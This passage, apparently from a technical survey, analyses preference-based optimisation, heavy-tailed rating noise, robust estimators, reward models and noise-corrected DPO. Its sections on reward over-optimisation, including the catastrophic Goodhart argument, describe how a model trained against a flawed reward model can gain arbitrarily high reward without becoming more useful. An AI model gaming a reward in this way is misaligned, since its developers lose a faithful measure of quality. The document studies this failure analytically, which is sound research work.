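Any rescaling of V that preserves the order of the settings leaves every error-free comparison unchanged, but it can change the gradient's length. Whether that length is at most ε therefore depends on how V is scaled as well as on the preferences.

Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, do not use the score V. They start from a preference between any two settings and call a setting optimal if it is no worse than every permitted alternative. If majority preferences form a loop, each setting in the loop is worse than another, so none of them is optimal and dropping the score doesn't solve the problem.

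Scheinberg and Xiong measure progress by the gap, which is the shortest distance to an optimal setting from any setting that people consider exactly as good as the current one. Suppose there are two parameters, and the settings as good as the current one form an ellipse centred on the optimum, 1 unit from it at the nearest points and 10 at the farthest. A model at a farthest point is 10 units from the optimum, but its gap is 1, because an equally good model is only 1 unit from the optimum. The gap is in units of the parameters, so a small gap needn't mean that people would notice little difference in quality.

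The direction at right angles to the set of equally good settings takes the place of the gradient. In d dimensions, the method finds d − 1 directions that run approximately along this set, which leaves one direction that points across it. This takes on the order of d·log(d/ε) comparisons, where ε is the permitted error in the direction. Any method provably needs at least on the order of d·log(1/ε).

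Moving repeatedly in the preferred direction brings the gap below ε after at most of order dD²/ε² comparisons, where D is the distance from the starting point to the optimal set and logarithms are again left out. The proof requires three conditions:

- The settings at least as good as any given one form a convex set, with no dents or separate pieces.
- The boundaries of these sets are smooth enough to have a clear direction across them.
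- Near the optimum, the scale on which the boundaries are smooth shrinks in a controlled way.

An adaptive version achieves nearly the same rate without knowing D.

This ε measures distance between parameters, so the result doesn't belong in the table. It also assumes error-free answers. Scheinberg and Xiong exclude votes that become less reliable as two options get closer in quality, because defining such votes already requires a numerical difference. This is a large exclusion for human feedback, and it also gives up information. Mistakes increase the number of votes needed, but if the link between quality differences and vote probabilities is known, they also make it possible to recover a scale from the votes.

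### Do worst-case bounds matter in practice?

Experiments have needed far less feedback than the theorems require, most strikingly when Sign-SZPO improved robot controllers by comparing single runs. Some of the bounds are clearly loose, including the one for the inverse-link method. A developer who used the table to budget for raters would probably greatly overestimate the cost, and might reject a method that works.

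The experiments don't show that the guarantees are irrelevant, however. In Sign-SZPO, Zhang and Ying suggest that single runs may have been enough because the controllers were still far from optimal, so the limit on what votes can distinguish hadn't yet taken effect. Early in training the gradient is large, so a perturbation makes a visible difference. A method can make good progress at this stage and still be unable to finish, because the feedback needed can grow steeply as the gradient shrinks. If it grows like 1/ε⁶, reducing the gradient's length to 0.1 takes a million times as much feedback as reducing it to 1.

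The objection is also weaker against lower bounds. Scheinberg and Xiong defend worst-case analysis as a way to learn how much room an algorithm has for improvement, and Jamieson and colleagues' result does this with an unusually easy worst case. The objectives they use are smooth and round with one peak, so a developer can't hope that the real objective has a friendlier shape. Methods need many votes on these objectives because the votes barely favour the better version. They could still need fewer in practice if only a few directions affect quality, or if people detect small differences better than the logistic link implies.

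A developer could test the second possibility by halving the perturbation size. If V is nearly linear over that distance, the difference in quality also halves, so a win rate of 52.5% should fall to about 51.25% if p = 1, but to about 50.3% if p = 3. With 10,000 independent votes at the smaller size, those two results would be about two standard errors apart.

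## Heavy-tailed noise

The feedback estimates for scores have so far assumed that rating errors have a finite variance. If extreme errors are frequent enough, this assumption fails, and a method may need far more ratings than those estimates suggest. As before, the probability of an error larger than t is at most (σ/t)^p, so a smaller tail exponent p means a heavier tail. (This p is unrelated to the exponent for how votes respond to small differences in quality.)

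### How one extreme value ruins an average

Suppose raters use a scale with no upper or lower limit, and a perturbed model is better by 0.1 points. A developer collects 100 score differences, of which 99 are 0.1 and one is −50. The average is −0.40, so the optimiser moves away from the better model. Bringing the average back to zero would take about 400 more differences of 0.1.

When rating errors are heavy-tailed, collecting more ratings also produces larger extreme errors. The largest of n errors is typically about σn^(1/p), because about one error in n exceeds that size.

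| Errors | Typical largest of 1,000 | Its effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ | 3.3σ | 0.003σ |
| p = 2 | 32σ | 0.03σ |
| p = 1.5 | 100σ | 0.1σ |
| p = 1.2 | 316σ | 0.3σ |

An average of 1,000 normal errors has a standard error of 0.03σ, and the largest error contributes only about a tenth of that amount. When p is below 2, the largest error can account for much of the total. Dividing σn^(1/p) by n gives σn^(−(p−1)/p), the slow rate at which averaging reduces heavy-tailed noise. In 2023, Kornilov and colleagues proved that the error in averages of random vectors shrinks at least this fast, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

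The variance can be infinite even at p = 2. El Bakkali and colleagues give the example of an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. This error satisfies their tail condition but not the more common one, which requires the average of |error|^p to be finite.

### Where heavy tails can arise

A 7-point scale rules out heavy-tailed errors, but there are four other places where they could arise.

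Heavy-tailed noise can enter through the private judgement behind a vote. Each vote is a single bit, so an extreme misjudgement counts no more than a slight one, but heavy-tailed misjudgements still change the link function. Suppose the error in a rater's perceived difference follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. An output that is better by 20 then gets 99.88% of the votes, which the inverse logistic function converts to a difference of 6.7. A difference of 0.1 becomes 0.14. The larger difference is 200 times the smaller one before conversion but only 47 times after it, so the optimiser gives too little weight to rare large losses.

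Reward models are another possible source, because their scores are usually unbounded. The outputs themselves are a third, if a few are disastrous and the quality measure has no lower limit, as when an agent can lose any amount of money. In this third case, the extreme value is a correct measurement of something V is meant to include.

The evidence is strongest for the last source, gradient noise, which is how far the gradient on one random example departs from the average gradient. El Bakkali and colleagues cite measurements from pretraining the language model BERT, where estimates of the variance did not stabilise as the sample grew, and from image classification, where the estimated tail exponents were below 2.

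### What researchers have measured in reward models

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with Starling. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

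Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. If a chatbot produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the models' errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, because the test measured total scores rather than errors.

They also show why a heavy tail in a reward model's errors would matter. Developers usually penalise the trained model for its KL divergence from the original, which measures how far its output probabilities have moved. If errors above t occur with probability t^(−1.5), raising the frequency of errors above 10,000 from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds at least 1 to the average reward but only about 0.0004 to the KL divergence. Errors above a million can provide the same gain with an even smaller increase in KL divergence. The model could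 therefore get an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If the tail were exponential, a gain of about 1 would increase the KL divergence by about 1, however high the threshold. Limiting the reward also prevents the problem.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a different penalty, the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more strongly. They cite Kwa and colleagues as evidence that reward-model scores are heavy-tailed, although that study found mostly light tails. Their own experiments use artificially constructed heavy tails and deliberate attacks on the reward model.

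"Heavy-tailed" also has a weaker meaning in these two papers. Kwa and colleagues use it for any tail that shrinks more slowly than every exponential, and Zhang and colleagues include tails that shrink like exp(−√t). An error with a tail like exp(−√t) still has finite variance, so averaging reduces it at the normal rate. Even clear evidence of heavy tails in this weaker sense would therefore not show that p is below 2.

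None of these measurements concerns people's ratings. A developer using an open-ended scale could check for a heavy tail by recalculating the variance as they add more ratings of the same kind. If the variance keeps jumping upwards, the tail may be heavy.

### Robust averages and their biases

Statisticians have several ways to limit the influence of extreme values, but all of them can introduce bias. In an earlier example, a new version improved 99% of outputs by 1 unit and worsened the other 1% by 200, so average quality fell by 1.01. With many accurate score differences, the common methods give the following results:

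| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.01 |
| Clipping each difference at 10 | +0.89 |
| Median of means, in groups of ten | +1 |
| Normalising each difference to size 1 | +0.98 |
| Majority vote | 99% for the new version |

Only the plain average shows that the new version is worse. But if the −200s were typing mistakes and the new version actually improved every output by 1, the data would be identical and only the plain average would be wrong. No formula can distinguish the two cases from the numbers alone. With human feedback, however, a developer can ask a second person to rate the outputs that received extreme scores, because a typing mistake is unlikely to recur.

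With tail exponent p, clipping at a threshold τ shifts the average by at most

σ^p / ((p − 1)τ^(p−1)).

For p = 1.5, the limit is 0.2σ at τ = 100σ and 0.02σ at τ = 10,000σ. Raising the threshold reduces this bias but increases the random error. The two are about equal when τ is near σn^(1/p), and both then shrink like n^(−(p−1)/p), no faster than the error of a plain average.

Clipping makes a single run more reliable. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 steps and wants at most a 1% chance that any of them has an error above some limit, which allows a failure rate of one in 100,000 per step. For p = 1.5, ignoring constants, the limit has to be about 2,150 times the typical error of a plain average, but only about 2.3 times that of a clipped average if clipping is used. But the best clipping threshold depends on σ and p, which the developer usually doesn't know.

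Median of means splits the ratings into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. In the example with one difference of −50, ten groups of ten would give nine averages of 0.1 and one of −4.9, so the median would be 0.1. Skewed data can bias this estimate. When 1% of outputs are disasters, most groups of ten contain none, so the median doesn't reflect them. A group needs at least 69 outputs to be more likely than not to include a disaster. Larger groups reduce the bias, but a fixed number of ratings then makes fewer groups, so it takes fewer bad ratings to spoil half of them.

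If errors are symmetric, the median is unbiased and works very well. *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Kornilov, Zmushko and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that the median of nine samples has finite variance for any p above 1, under a mild extra condition. The median of nine samples is extreme only if at least five are extreme in the same direction, which is much rarer than a single extreme value.

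Normalising keeps the direction of a gradient estimate but gives every step the same length. If the developer normalises after averaging, an extreme value can't cause a huge step, but it can still determine the direction. Normalising each measurement before averaging avoids this but discards the sizes of the differences, as does majority voting.

### Clipping in gradient estimates

Kornilov and colleagues' 2023 method was an early use of clipping in zeroth-order optimisation, and they knew of no earlier gradient-free method that allowed infinite variance. It applies to a V with no false peaks, which needn't be smooth. The method smooths V over a small ball, averages two-point gradient estimates from many directions, clips the length of the resulting vector, and passes it to an accelerated optimiser. With high probability, it brings V within ε of its maximum after about

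(√d/ε)^(p/(p−1))

evaluations, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is d/ε² for p = 2, d^1.5/ε³ for p = 1.5 and d³/ε⁶ for p = 1.2. If enough evaluations can run in parallel, the number of successive rounds is only about d^(1/4)/ε, whatever the tail exponent. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 32 rounds.

El Bakkali and colleagues (2026) extended guarantees of this kind to smooth objectives that can have many peaks. Their method, RSC-ZO, clips each measurement before averaging. Each step works as follows:

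1. Draw a random direction u of length one.
2. Evaluate the models at θ + μu and θ − μu with the same random conditions, and divide the difference by 2μ to estimate the slope along u.
3. Clip the slope to between −τ and τ.
4. Repeat for n directions, multiply each clipped slope by its direction, and average the results.
5. Multiply the average by d and move a short distance along it.

Slopes should be clipped before they are averaged, because clipping the averaged vector shortens it without changing its direction. Suppose g = (3, 4) and we measure the slope along each parameter twice. The correct measurements are 3, 3, 4 and 4, but an error changes one of the 3s to −60. Averaging then gives (−28.5, 4), which points downhill. Clipping this vector to length 5 gives (−4.95, 0.69), which still points downhill. Clipping each slope to between −5 and 5 before averaging gives (−1, 4), which points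 uphill, 51 degrees from g.

El Bakkali and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 100 parameters, p = 1.5 and 256 directions per step. The method was unstable without clipping. Clipping after averaging stabilised it, but the optimiser stopped short of the target, and the estimates were no better aligned with the gradient than without clipping. Clipping each slope before averaging improved the alignment, and the optimiser reached the target.

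Their theorem guarantees, with high probability in a single run, that the average squared gradient length is at most ε². The number of steps grows like 1/ε², and each step needs about (√d/ε)^(p/(p−1)) directions. Multiplying the two gives the total number of evaluations:

| Tail exponent p | Evaluations | With d = 100 and ε = 0.1 | Factor for halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d·ε⁻⁴ | 1 million | 16 |
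| 1.5 | d^1.5·ε⁻⁵ | 100 million | 32 |
| 1.2 | d³·ε⁻⁸ | 100 trillion | 256 |

These figures omit logarithmic factors and constants, including the total possible gain in V. The first row matches the usual rate for finite variance when both evaluations share their errors. In every row, the figure grows with 1/ε at the same rate as for the best possible method that observes noisy gradients directly.

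El Bakkali and colleagues also used RSC-ZO to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, on 512 examples per task, and compared it with MeZO, a memory-saving two-point method. With one direction per step, RSC-ZO raised accuracy from 74.2% to 83.0% on SNLI and from 67.9% to 75.5% on MNLI, which both test whether one sentence follows from another. On TREC, a question-classification task, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 92.4%. The evaluations used labelled examples rather than people's ratings. Clipping shortens large steps whatever their cause, so the gains don't show that the noise was heavy-tailed.

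The researchers chose the clipping threshold for each task from six candidates, because the formula for the best threshold depends on unknown quantities. With human feedback, trying six thresholds could mean paying for six training runs.

### When each rating has a new error

RSC-ZO's guarantee requires that both evaluations share the same random draw and that, for any fixed draw, the result varies smoothly with the parameters. El Bakkali and colleagues state that their theory doesn't cover errors added separately to each measured value, or systems that can't repeat the same random conditions. Both exclusions apply to human feedback, because each rating has its own error. Generated text also breaks the smoothness condition.

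When every score has a new error, RSC-ZO's tiny μ requires even more directions under heavy-tailed noise. Setting μ to ε/(Ld) instead of ε/L multiplies the number of directions needed by d^(p/(p−1)). For d = 1,000 and p = 1.5, the factor is a billion, compared with the earlier factor of a million for finite variance.

The method in *Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* also clips two-point estimates and allows an objective with kinks, but it doesn't solve this problem because it uses the same random draw for both evaluations.

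Kornilov and colleagues' 2025 paper does give a bound that allows new errors. The method averages many scores for each of two versions and takes a fixed step towards the one with the higher average. It needs about

(d/ε²)^((2p−1)/(p−1))

scores, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This is d³/ε⁶ for p = 2, d⁴/ε⁸ for p = 1.5 and d⁷/ε¹⁴ for p = 1.2. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10¹², 10¹⁶ and 10²⁸. The first total is higher than the earlier d²/ε⁶ for finite variance, partly because fixed steps ignore the size of each difference. The tail exponent here describes errors in scores rather than in gradients, so the same value of p doesn't mean the same noise as in RSC-ZO's table.

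### Replacing averages with majority votes

The same paper shows that votes can avoid most of this increase if the errors are symmetric. Its method compares θ + γe with θ − γe, where e is a random unit vector, and moves a distance γ towards the winner. The basic version makes one comparison per step, and the other makes M comparisons and follows the majority.

Without majority voting, the proof bounds the average gradient length by a quantity of order

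√d × [H/(Tγ) + Lγ + σ/γ],

ignoring a logarithm. More steps reduce only the first term. A smaller γ reduces the second but increases the third, so the noise sets a limit on accuracy. Kornilov and colleagues say that the method can tolerate noise of about ε²/√d, which is 0.001 points for d = 100 and ε = 0.1. Their inequality supports only about ε²/d, or 0.0001 points, because the last two terms add up to at least 2√(Lσ) at the best γ. The noise limit in Wang and colleagues' proof is of the same order.

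Both figures are far below the 1.5-point standard deviation of a single rating in the earlier examples. If the variance is finite, reducing the error of the average to about 0.001 would take 2.25 million ratings per version. If 1.5 is instead the scale of errors with p = 1.5, it would take roughly 3.4 billion ratings per version.

Majority voting replaces σ in the bound with a_pσ/√M, where

a_p = ((p + 1)/(p − 1))^(1/p).

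If M is large enough, the method needs about d³H/ε⁶ votes in total, the same order as Sign-SZPO. For d = 100, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 2 × 10¹³ votes. The number of votes per step is proportional to a_p², so moving from p = 2 to p = 1.2 multiplies it by only about 18. With averaged scores, the same change multiplied the total in the example by 10¹⁶.

The guarantee holds with high probability, and voters compare single noisy values rather than large batches. The assumption that the noise is symmetric and has a single peak makes this possible. With symmetric noise, an extreme error is as likely to favour one version as the other, and it counts as one vote either way. The single peak ensures that small differences still affect the vote. If the combined error in a comparison were always +1 or −1, with equal probability, a quality difference of 0.1 would never change the result, and each version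 would be equally likely to win the vote.

Kornilov and colleagues tested the version without majority voting on RoBERTa-large, with 16 examples in a few-shot setting:

| Task | Before fine-tuning | MeZO | One comparison per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 79.0% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| MNLI | 48.8% | 58.7% | 63.8% |
| TREC | 32.0% | 76.9% | 77.2% |

The improvement over MeZO is substantial only on MNLI, and the results have no margins of error. A computer, rather than human raters, compared the model's performance on labelled examples. The test therefore shows that discarding the size of a difference needn't hurt training, but it doesn't show how the method handles human error.

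### When the noise isn't symmetric

If two versions have independent errors with the same skewed distribution, the difference between those errors is still symmetric, so most votes favour the better version. But skew can mislead the majority when the perturbation changes the shape of the error distribution.

This can happen even when the two versions are nearly identical. Suppose 1% of the current model's outputs are disasters with a quality of −50, and the quality of the rest is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A perturbation improves the ordinary outputs by 0.01 but raises the share of disasters to 1.1%. Average quality falls by 0.04. Yet if raters always identify the better output, the perturbed version wins 50.23% of the votes, because the slight improvement affects almost every comparison while the extra disasters affect only one in a thousand.

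With about 130,000 independent votes, the majority would choose the worse version 95% of the time. The noise in this example has a finite variance, so the failure doesn't require heavy tails. A developer could ask raters to flag disasters separately, but would need about 83,000 outputs from each version for the increase in disasters from 1% to 1.1% to reach two standard errors.

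## Fitting a reward model or correcting the loss instead

Perturbation methods use each rating to estimate the slope of V at one setting of the parameters. Developers more often treat ratings as evidence about the outputs. They fit a reward model to the ratings, then train against its predictions without asking people for more ratings.

### How one fit averages over many prompts

A reward model usually starts as a language model. The developer removes its last layer, so that it turns a prompt and an output into a list of k numbers φ(x, y), called features, and adds a layer that computes a weighted sum of them. As Liu and colleagues explain, finding the weights η is then a logistic regression. The developer looks for the weights that make the observed votes most probable, by maximising the sum over all comparisons of

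log F(⟨η, φ(winner) − φ(loser)⟩), where F is the logistic link function.

Every vote affects the same k weights, so votes on other prompts can offset an error in one vote. If a rater picks a muddled answer by mistake, other raters' votes for clear answers to other questions outweigh it.

When votes are close to even and γ = 1, the variance of a predicted quality difference is about 4k/n on average, where n is the number of comparisons and k is the number of features. A panel of m raters judging a single pair would give a variance of 4/m, so the fit estimates each pair about as precisely as if n/k people had judged it. LLaMA 7B produces 4,096 features, so 300,000 comparisons with one vote each would be about as precise as having 73 people judge every pair. The inverse-link method would need a new panel of that size for each pair. This calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes fixed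 features whose weighted sum can express quality, whereas developers usually retrain the whole reward model.

### Why old ratings keep their value

A vote between two outputs is evidence about the difference in their quality. That difference doesn't depend on θ, so the vote stays valid after the language model changes. A perturbation estimate goes out of date as θ changes. If V is L-smooth, the old estimate may have no relation to the new gradient once θ has moved a distance of ‖g‖/L. A developer could still keep the votes from a perturbation run and fit a reward model to them later.

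Reuse works only if the old outputs resemble the new ones. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, measure this with a number κ, which compares how much features vary among the trained model's outputs with how much they vary among the starting model's. The number of comparisons in their bound is proportional to κ. Suppose a feature that tracks length has a variance of 0.01 among the starting model's answers, which are nearly all the same length, and a variance of 1 among the trained model's. Then κ is at least 100, and raters have seen few differences in length. This mismatch may explain the reward model's near-zero result in Zhang and Ying's HalfCheetah test, where it was fitted only to the starting controller's behaviour.

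### How optimisation finds the errors

A rater's mistakes vary from one rating to the next, but a reward model's error on a given output is the same every time. Scoring more outputs doesn't remove these errors, and training moves towards the outputs that the reward model overrates.

Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors are independent of quality and have the same spread. Of 100 outputs, the one with the highest predicted score has, on average, a predicted score 3.5 above the mean but a true quality only 1.8 above it. The error on that output averages 1.8, although the errors average zero across all 100 outputs.

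In this example, true quality keeps rising with more candidates, but half as fast as the score. It falls only if errors grow faster than quality among the highest-scoring outputs, which can happen when those outputs look unlike anything the raters saw. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how the score continues to improve while true quality stalls and then falls. The penalty on KL divergence from the original model is meant to stop training before that point.

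Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the stopping point depends on the amount of data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, which a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled in place of people. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, picked the answer with the highest predicted score among N of them, and recorded the best true score over all values of N.

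This peak rose very slowly with the number of comparisons n. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in n. (A curve in log n did almost as well, at 99.0%.) According to their theory, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2an)}),

where s is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, and a is the fraction of outputs relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because n comparisons involve at most 2n outputs, so the developer has information about roughly 2an relevant ones, and the best of m normally distributed qualities is only about s√(2 log m) above average. With a = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8s to 5.2s. The formula also suggests that K should grow in proportion to log n. Optimising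 less leaves gains unused, and optimising more risks pursuing the reward model's errors.

The theory treats the qualities of different outputs as independent, so a vote gives no information about outputs that nobody compared. It therefore leaves out the main reason to fit a reward model, which is that it can generalise to those outputs. The experiments do include this generalisation.

To test the effect of noise, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The curve in √(log n) still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. This shows that the peak grew in a similar way despite the noise, but it doesn't measure how much the noise reduced quality. Bradley-Terry noise mostly changes labels on close pairs, where a mistake does little harm. The researchers did not test human preferences, or actual training instead of picking the best answer,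 and leave both to future work.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the two stages. RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref. The best model for that objective has a known formula,

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

and solving it for quality gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

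The last term cancels when two outputs answer the same prompt, so the language model's probabilities can serve as a reward model. Let h be the log-ratio log[π/π_ref] for the winner minus the log-ratio for the loser. DPO minimises the average of −log F(βh) over all labelled pairs. If the model has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, then h = log 4, and with β = 0.1 the model predicts that the winner gets 53% of the votes.

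This loss depends only on the probabilities of texts that already exist, so backpropagation can compute its gradient in all d parameters without perturbing the model. DPO is still prone to over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites evidence that DPO and related methods degrade in a similar way as they move further from the reference model.

### Correcting for flipped labels

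Suppose each label flips at random with probability q, which is below one half. Write T for the loss under the correct label and W for the loss under the wrong one. The developer can't tell which label is correct but can calculate both losses, so robust DPO gives weight A to the loss for the observed label and weight B to the loss for the reversed one. The result is AT + BW if the label is correct and AW + BT if it flipped. On average, that is

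[(1 − q)A + qB]T + [qA + (1 − q)B]W.

For the average to equal T, the first bracket must be one and the second zero. This gives A = (1 − q)/(1 − 2q) and B = −q/(1 − 2q), so the corrected loss is

[(1 − q) × loss for the observed label − q × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2q).

If 30% of labels are flipped (q = 0.3), the corrected loss is 1.75 times the loss on the observed label minus 0.75 times the loss on the opposite label. When the loss is T = 0.4 on the true label and W = 1.1 on the wrong one, the corrected loss is −0.125 if the observed label is correct and 1.625 if it is flipped. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, these values average 0.4, which is the loss on the true label.

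The correction increases the variance. The two possible values are now 1.75 apart, while T and W differ by only 0.7. Dividing by 1 − 2q stretches the gap by 1/(1 − 2q), so the flips contribute a variance of

q(1 − q)(W − T)²/(1 − 2q)².

In Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, robust DPO needs 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many comparisons as DPO with clean labels. This factor is 6.25 at q = 0.3 and 25 at q = 0.4. It also applies to win rates, so the correction removes the bias but cannot restore the lost information.

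With unlimited data, random flips don't reverse any preference. If 80% of people truly prefer an answer and q = 0.3, it wins 62% of the labels. Plain DPO would fit 62%, while robust DPO would recover the true 80%. Conservative DPO, an older variant that adds q times the reversed loss where robust DPO subtracts it, would fit 55%.

Another option is to build the flips into the link function and maximise the likelihood of the noisy labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is biased, meaning its average differs from the clean loss. But with the right q it also recovers the 80% as data accumulate, and it has a lower limit. The corrected loss on a single label has no lower limit, because its negative term grows without bound as the model becomes more confident. A model flexible enough to memorise every label could therefore keep lowering the corrected loss while learning the mistakes.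 The proof rules this out by bounding the parameters.

### When q is wrong or the flips aren't random

A developer can't infer the flip rate q from a single vote share. A share of 62% could come from an 80% preference with 30% flips, or from a 62% preference with none. Underestimating q is safer than overestimating it. Suppose the true preference is 80% and the true flip rate is 20%. Assuming a flip rate of 10% gives a fitted preference of 72.5%, and assuming 30% gives 95%. At an assumed 30%, the loss also has no minimum on any pair where the true preference is above 83%, so training would push the model to ever greater confidence on those pairs.

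Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows the flip rate q, but they tune it in practice. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, 0.1 worked best out of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, even though work cited by Im and Li puts the noise in that dataset above 25%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose the value by its accuracy on held-out labels, which are also noisy. The best value for training may also differ from the true flip rate if the errors aren't random flips.

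There are good reasons to doubt that all labels are equally reliable. *RE-PO* (2026) lists inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and low-effort or adversarial feedback among the causes of label noise, and criticises standard methods for treating all labels alike. Suppose half the raters flip 10% of their labels and the other half answer at random. The average flip rate is then 0.3, and a loss correction based on that rate is still unbiased if raters receive pairs at random. But it gives the random labels as much weight as the good ones, so it needs about twice as many labels as a method that ignores the raters who answer at random.

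Errors that favour one kind of answer cause more trouble. If raters' preference for length leaves the better, shorter answer with only 40% of the labels, correcting for a flip rate of q = 0.3 lowers its fitted share to 25%. The correction strengthens shared biases as well as preferences that flips have weakened, because it can't distinguish between them.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also distinguish wrongly ordered pairs from low-quality data points, which relabelling can't fix. They train against unfavourable variations of the dataset instead of assuming one flip rate. *DPO-PRO* (2025) argues that such methods are often too conservative, and accounts only for uncertainty in the preferences.

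### Experiments with injected noise

In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) randomly flipped labels in Golden HH, a dataset with 12,066 training pairs, and trained Llama2-7B on the resulting data. The figures give the share of test pairs that each model ordered correctly.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
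| DPO | 92.5% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| Conservative DPO | 96.0% | 90.9% | 83.2% | 65.6% |
| Robust DPO | 96.7% | 95.2% | 93.9% | 90.5% |
| Reward model | 96.6% | 92.7% | 90.2% | 86.3% |
| Reward model with corrected loss | 95.9% | 93.7% | 92.1% | 90.6% |

With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO fell almost to chance, while a separate reward model trained on equally noisy labels still ordered 86% of pairs correctly. Random flips leave every majority intact, so DPO probably fell because it fit individual wrong labels. The reward-model rows measure the reward model, not the language model a developer would train with it.

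The correction reduced accuracy on OASST1, a harder dataset. With phi-2, a smaller language model, robust DPO was less accurate than plain DPO at every noise rate, with 64.0% versus 66.9% at 10% noise and 45.2% versus 52.4% at 40%. Plain DPO's accuracy was low even with few injected flips, so the original labels may already contain a good deal of noise or disagreement that the injected rate doesn't include.

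Kong and colleagues' own method corrects labels instead of reweighting them. It trains a helper model on a few verified comparisons, then reverses a label if the helper assigns the preferred response a much lower probability than the rejected one. With 40% of Golden HH labels flipped, accuracy was 81.4% with 10 verified comparisons, 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200, so a few dozen careful judgements can help a lot. But the injected errors were all genuine mistakes. If raters really disagreed, the same procedure could reverse the minority's votes.

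Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also trained GPT2-large to write positive continuations of film reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped. They scored the output with a sentiment classifier, which served as the true reward. The average score was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched DPO trained on clean data. PPO averaged 0.78 with a reward model trained on the ordinary loss and 0.94 with one trained on the corrected loss.

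Im and Li, whose paper appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026, explain why some datasets tolerate flips better than others. Their theorem covers ordinary DPO and two relatives, and applies to training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. It represents prompts as points on a sphere in k dimensions, in two clusters with opposite right answers. If the clusters are far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the model gets wrong is at most a constant times

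exp(−kc²/(5(2 + c))),

where c measures how tight the clusters are. For k = 512, the exponential is 0.00004 at c = 1/2 but 0.47 at c = 1/8. The bound holds as long as the flip rate stays below one half by a margin of order ((2 + c)/c)√(log n/n). For loose clusters, the number of comparisons has to grow at least as fast as 1/(c²(1 − 2q)²), ignoring logarithms.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours, raising the flip rate from 0 to 50%. Accuracy began to decline at a higher flip rate for the behaviour whose clusters were further apart. In the theory, each answer is a single token, so the result is closer to classification than to a comparison of two long replies. The result also covers only training on a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand.

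### When to fit globally and when to estimate locally

Fitting a reward model makes better use of ratings than perturbation when quality depends on relatively few features of the outputs. The number of votes it needs grows with the number of features, k, while perturbation needs votes in proportion to the number of parameters, d, unless the gradient is sparse. In a language model, k is in the thousands and d is in the billions. The advantage can disappear when d is small. In GridWorld, with 100 parameters, perturbation did slightly better than a reward model with PPO.

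Reward models can also measure differences between two outputs so large that a direct vote is nearly unanimous. If other outputs lie between them at reward intervals of 2, each wins about 12% of the votes against the next one up, and the fit adds up the intervals. A reward model could therefore detect that the new version in the 60/40 example is worse on average, even though most individual votes favour it. This works only if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, whereas a majority vote doesn't require a link function.

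Local estimates have the advantage when the reward model's features miss something that raters care about. If raters check facts but the features don't reflect accuracy, collecting more votes won't fix the reward model. Its error misdirects training just as a bias shared by raters would. Perturbation methods use human ratings of the current model's outputs, so they don't add this error, but they are still affected by any bias in the raters.

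Such an error matters most late in training, when g is small and local estimates also need the most ratings. A developer could collect new comparisons of the current outputs and refit the reward model. People can also check the reward model's proposed direction, which takes much less feedback than finding one. In the earlier examples, checking one change took about 3,600 ratings, and estimating a gradient took 220 million.

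## Models with billions of parameters

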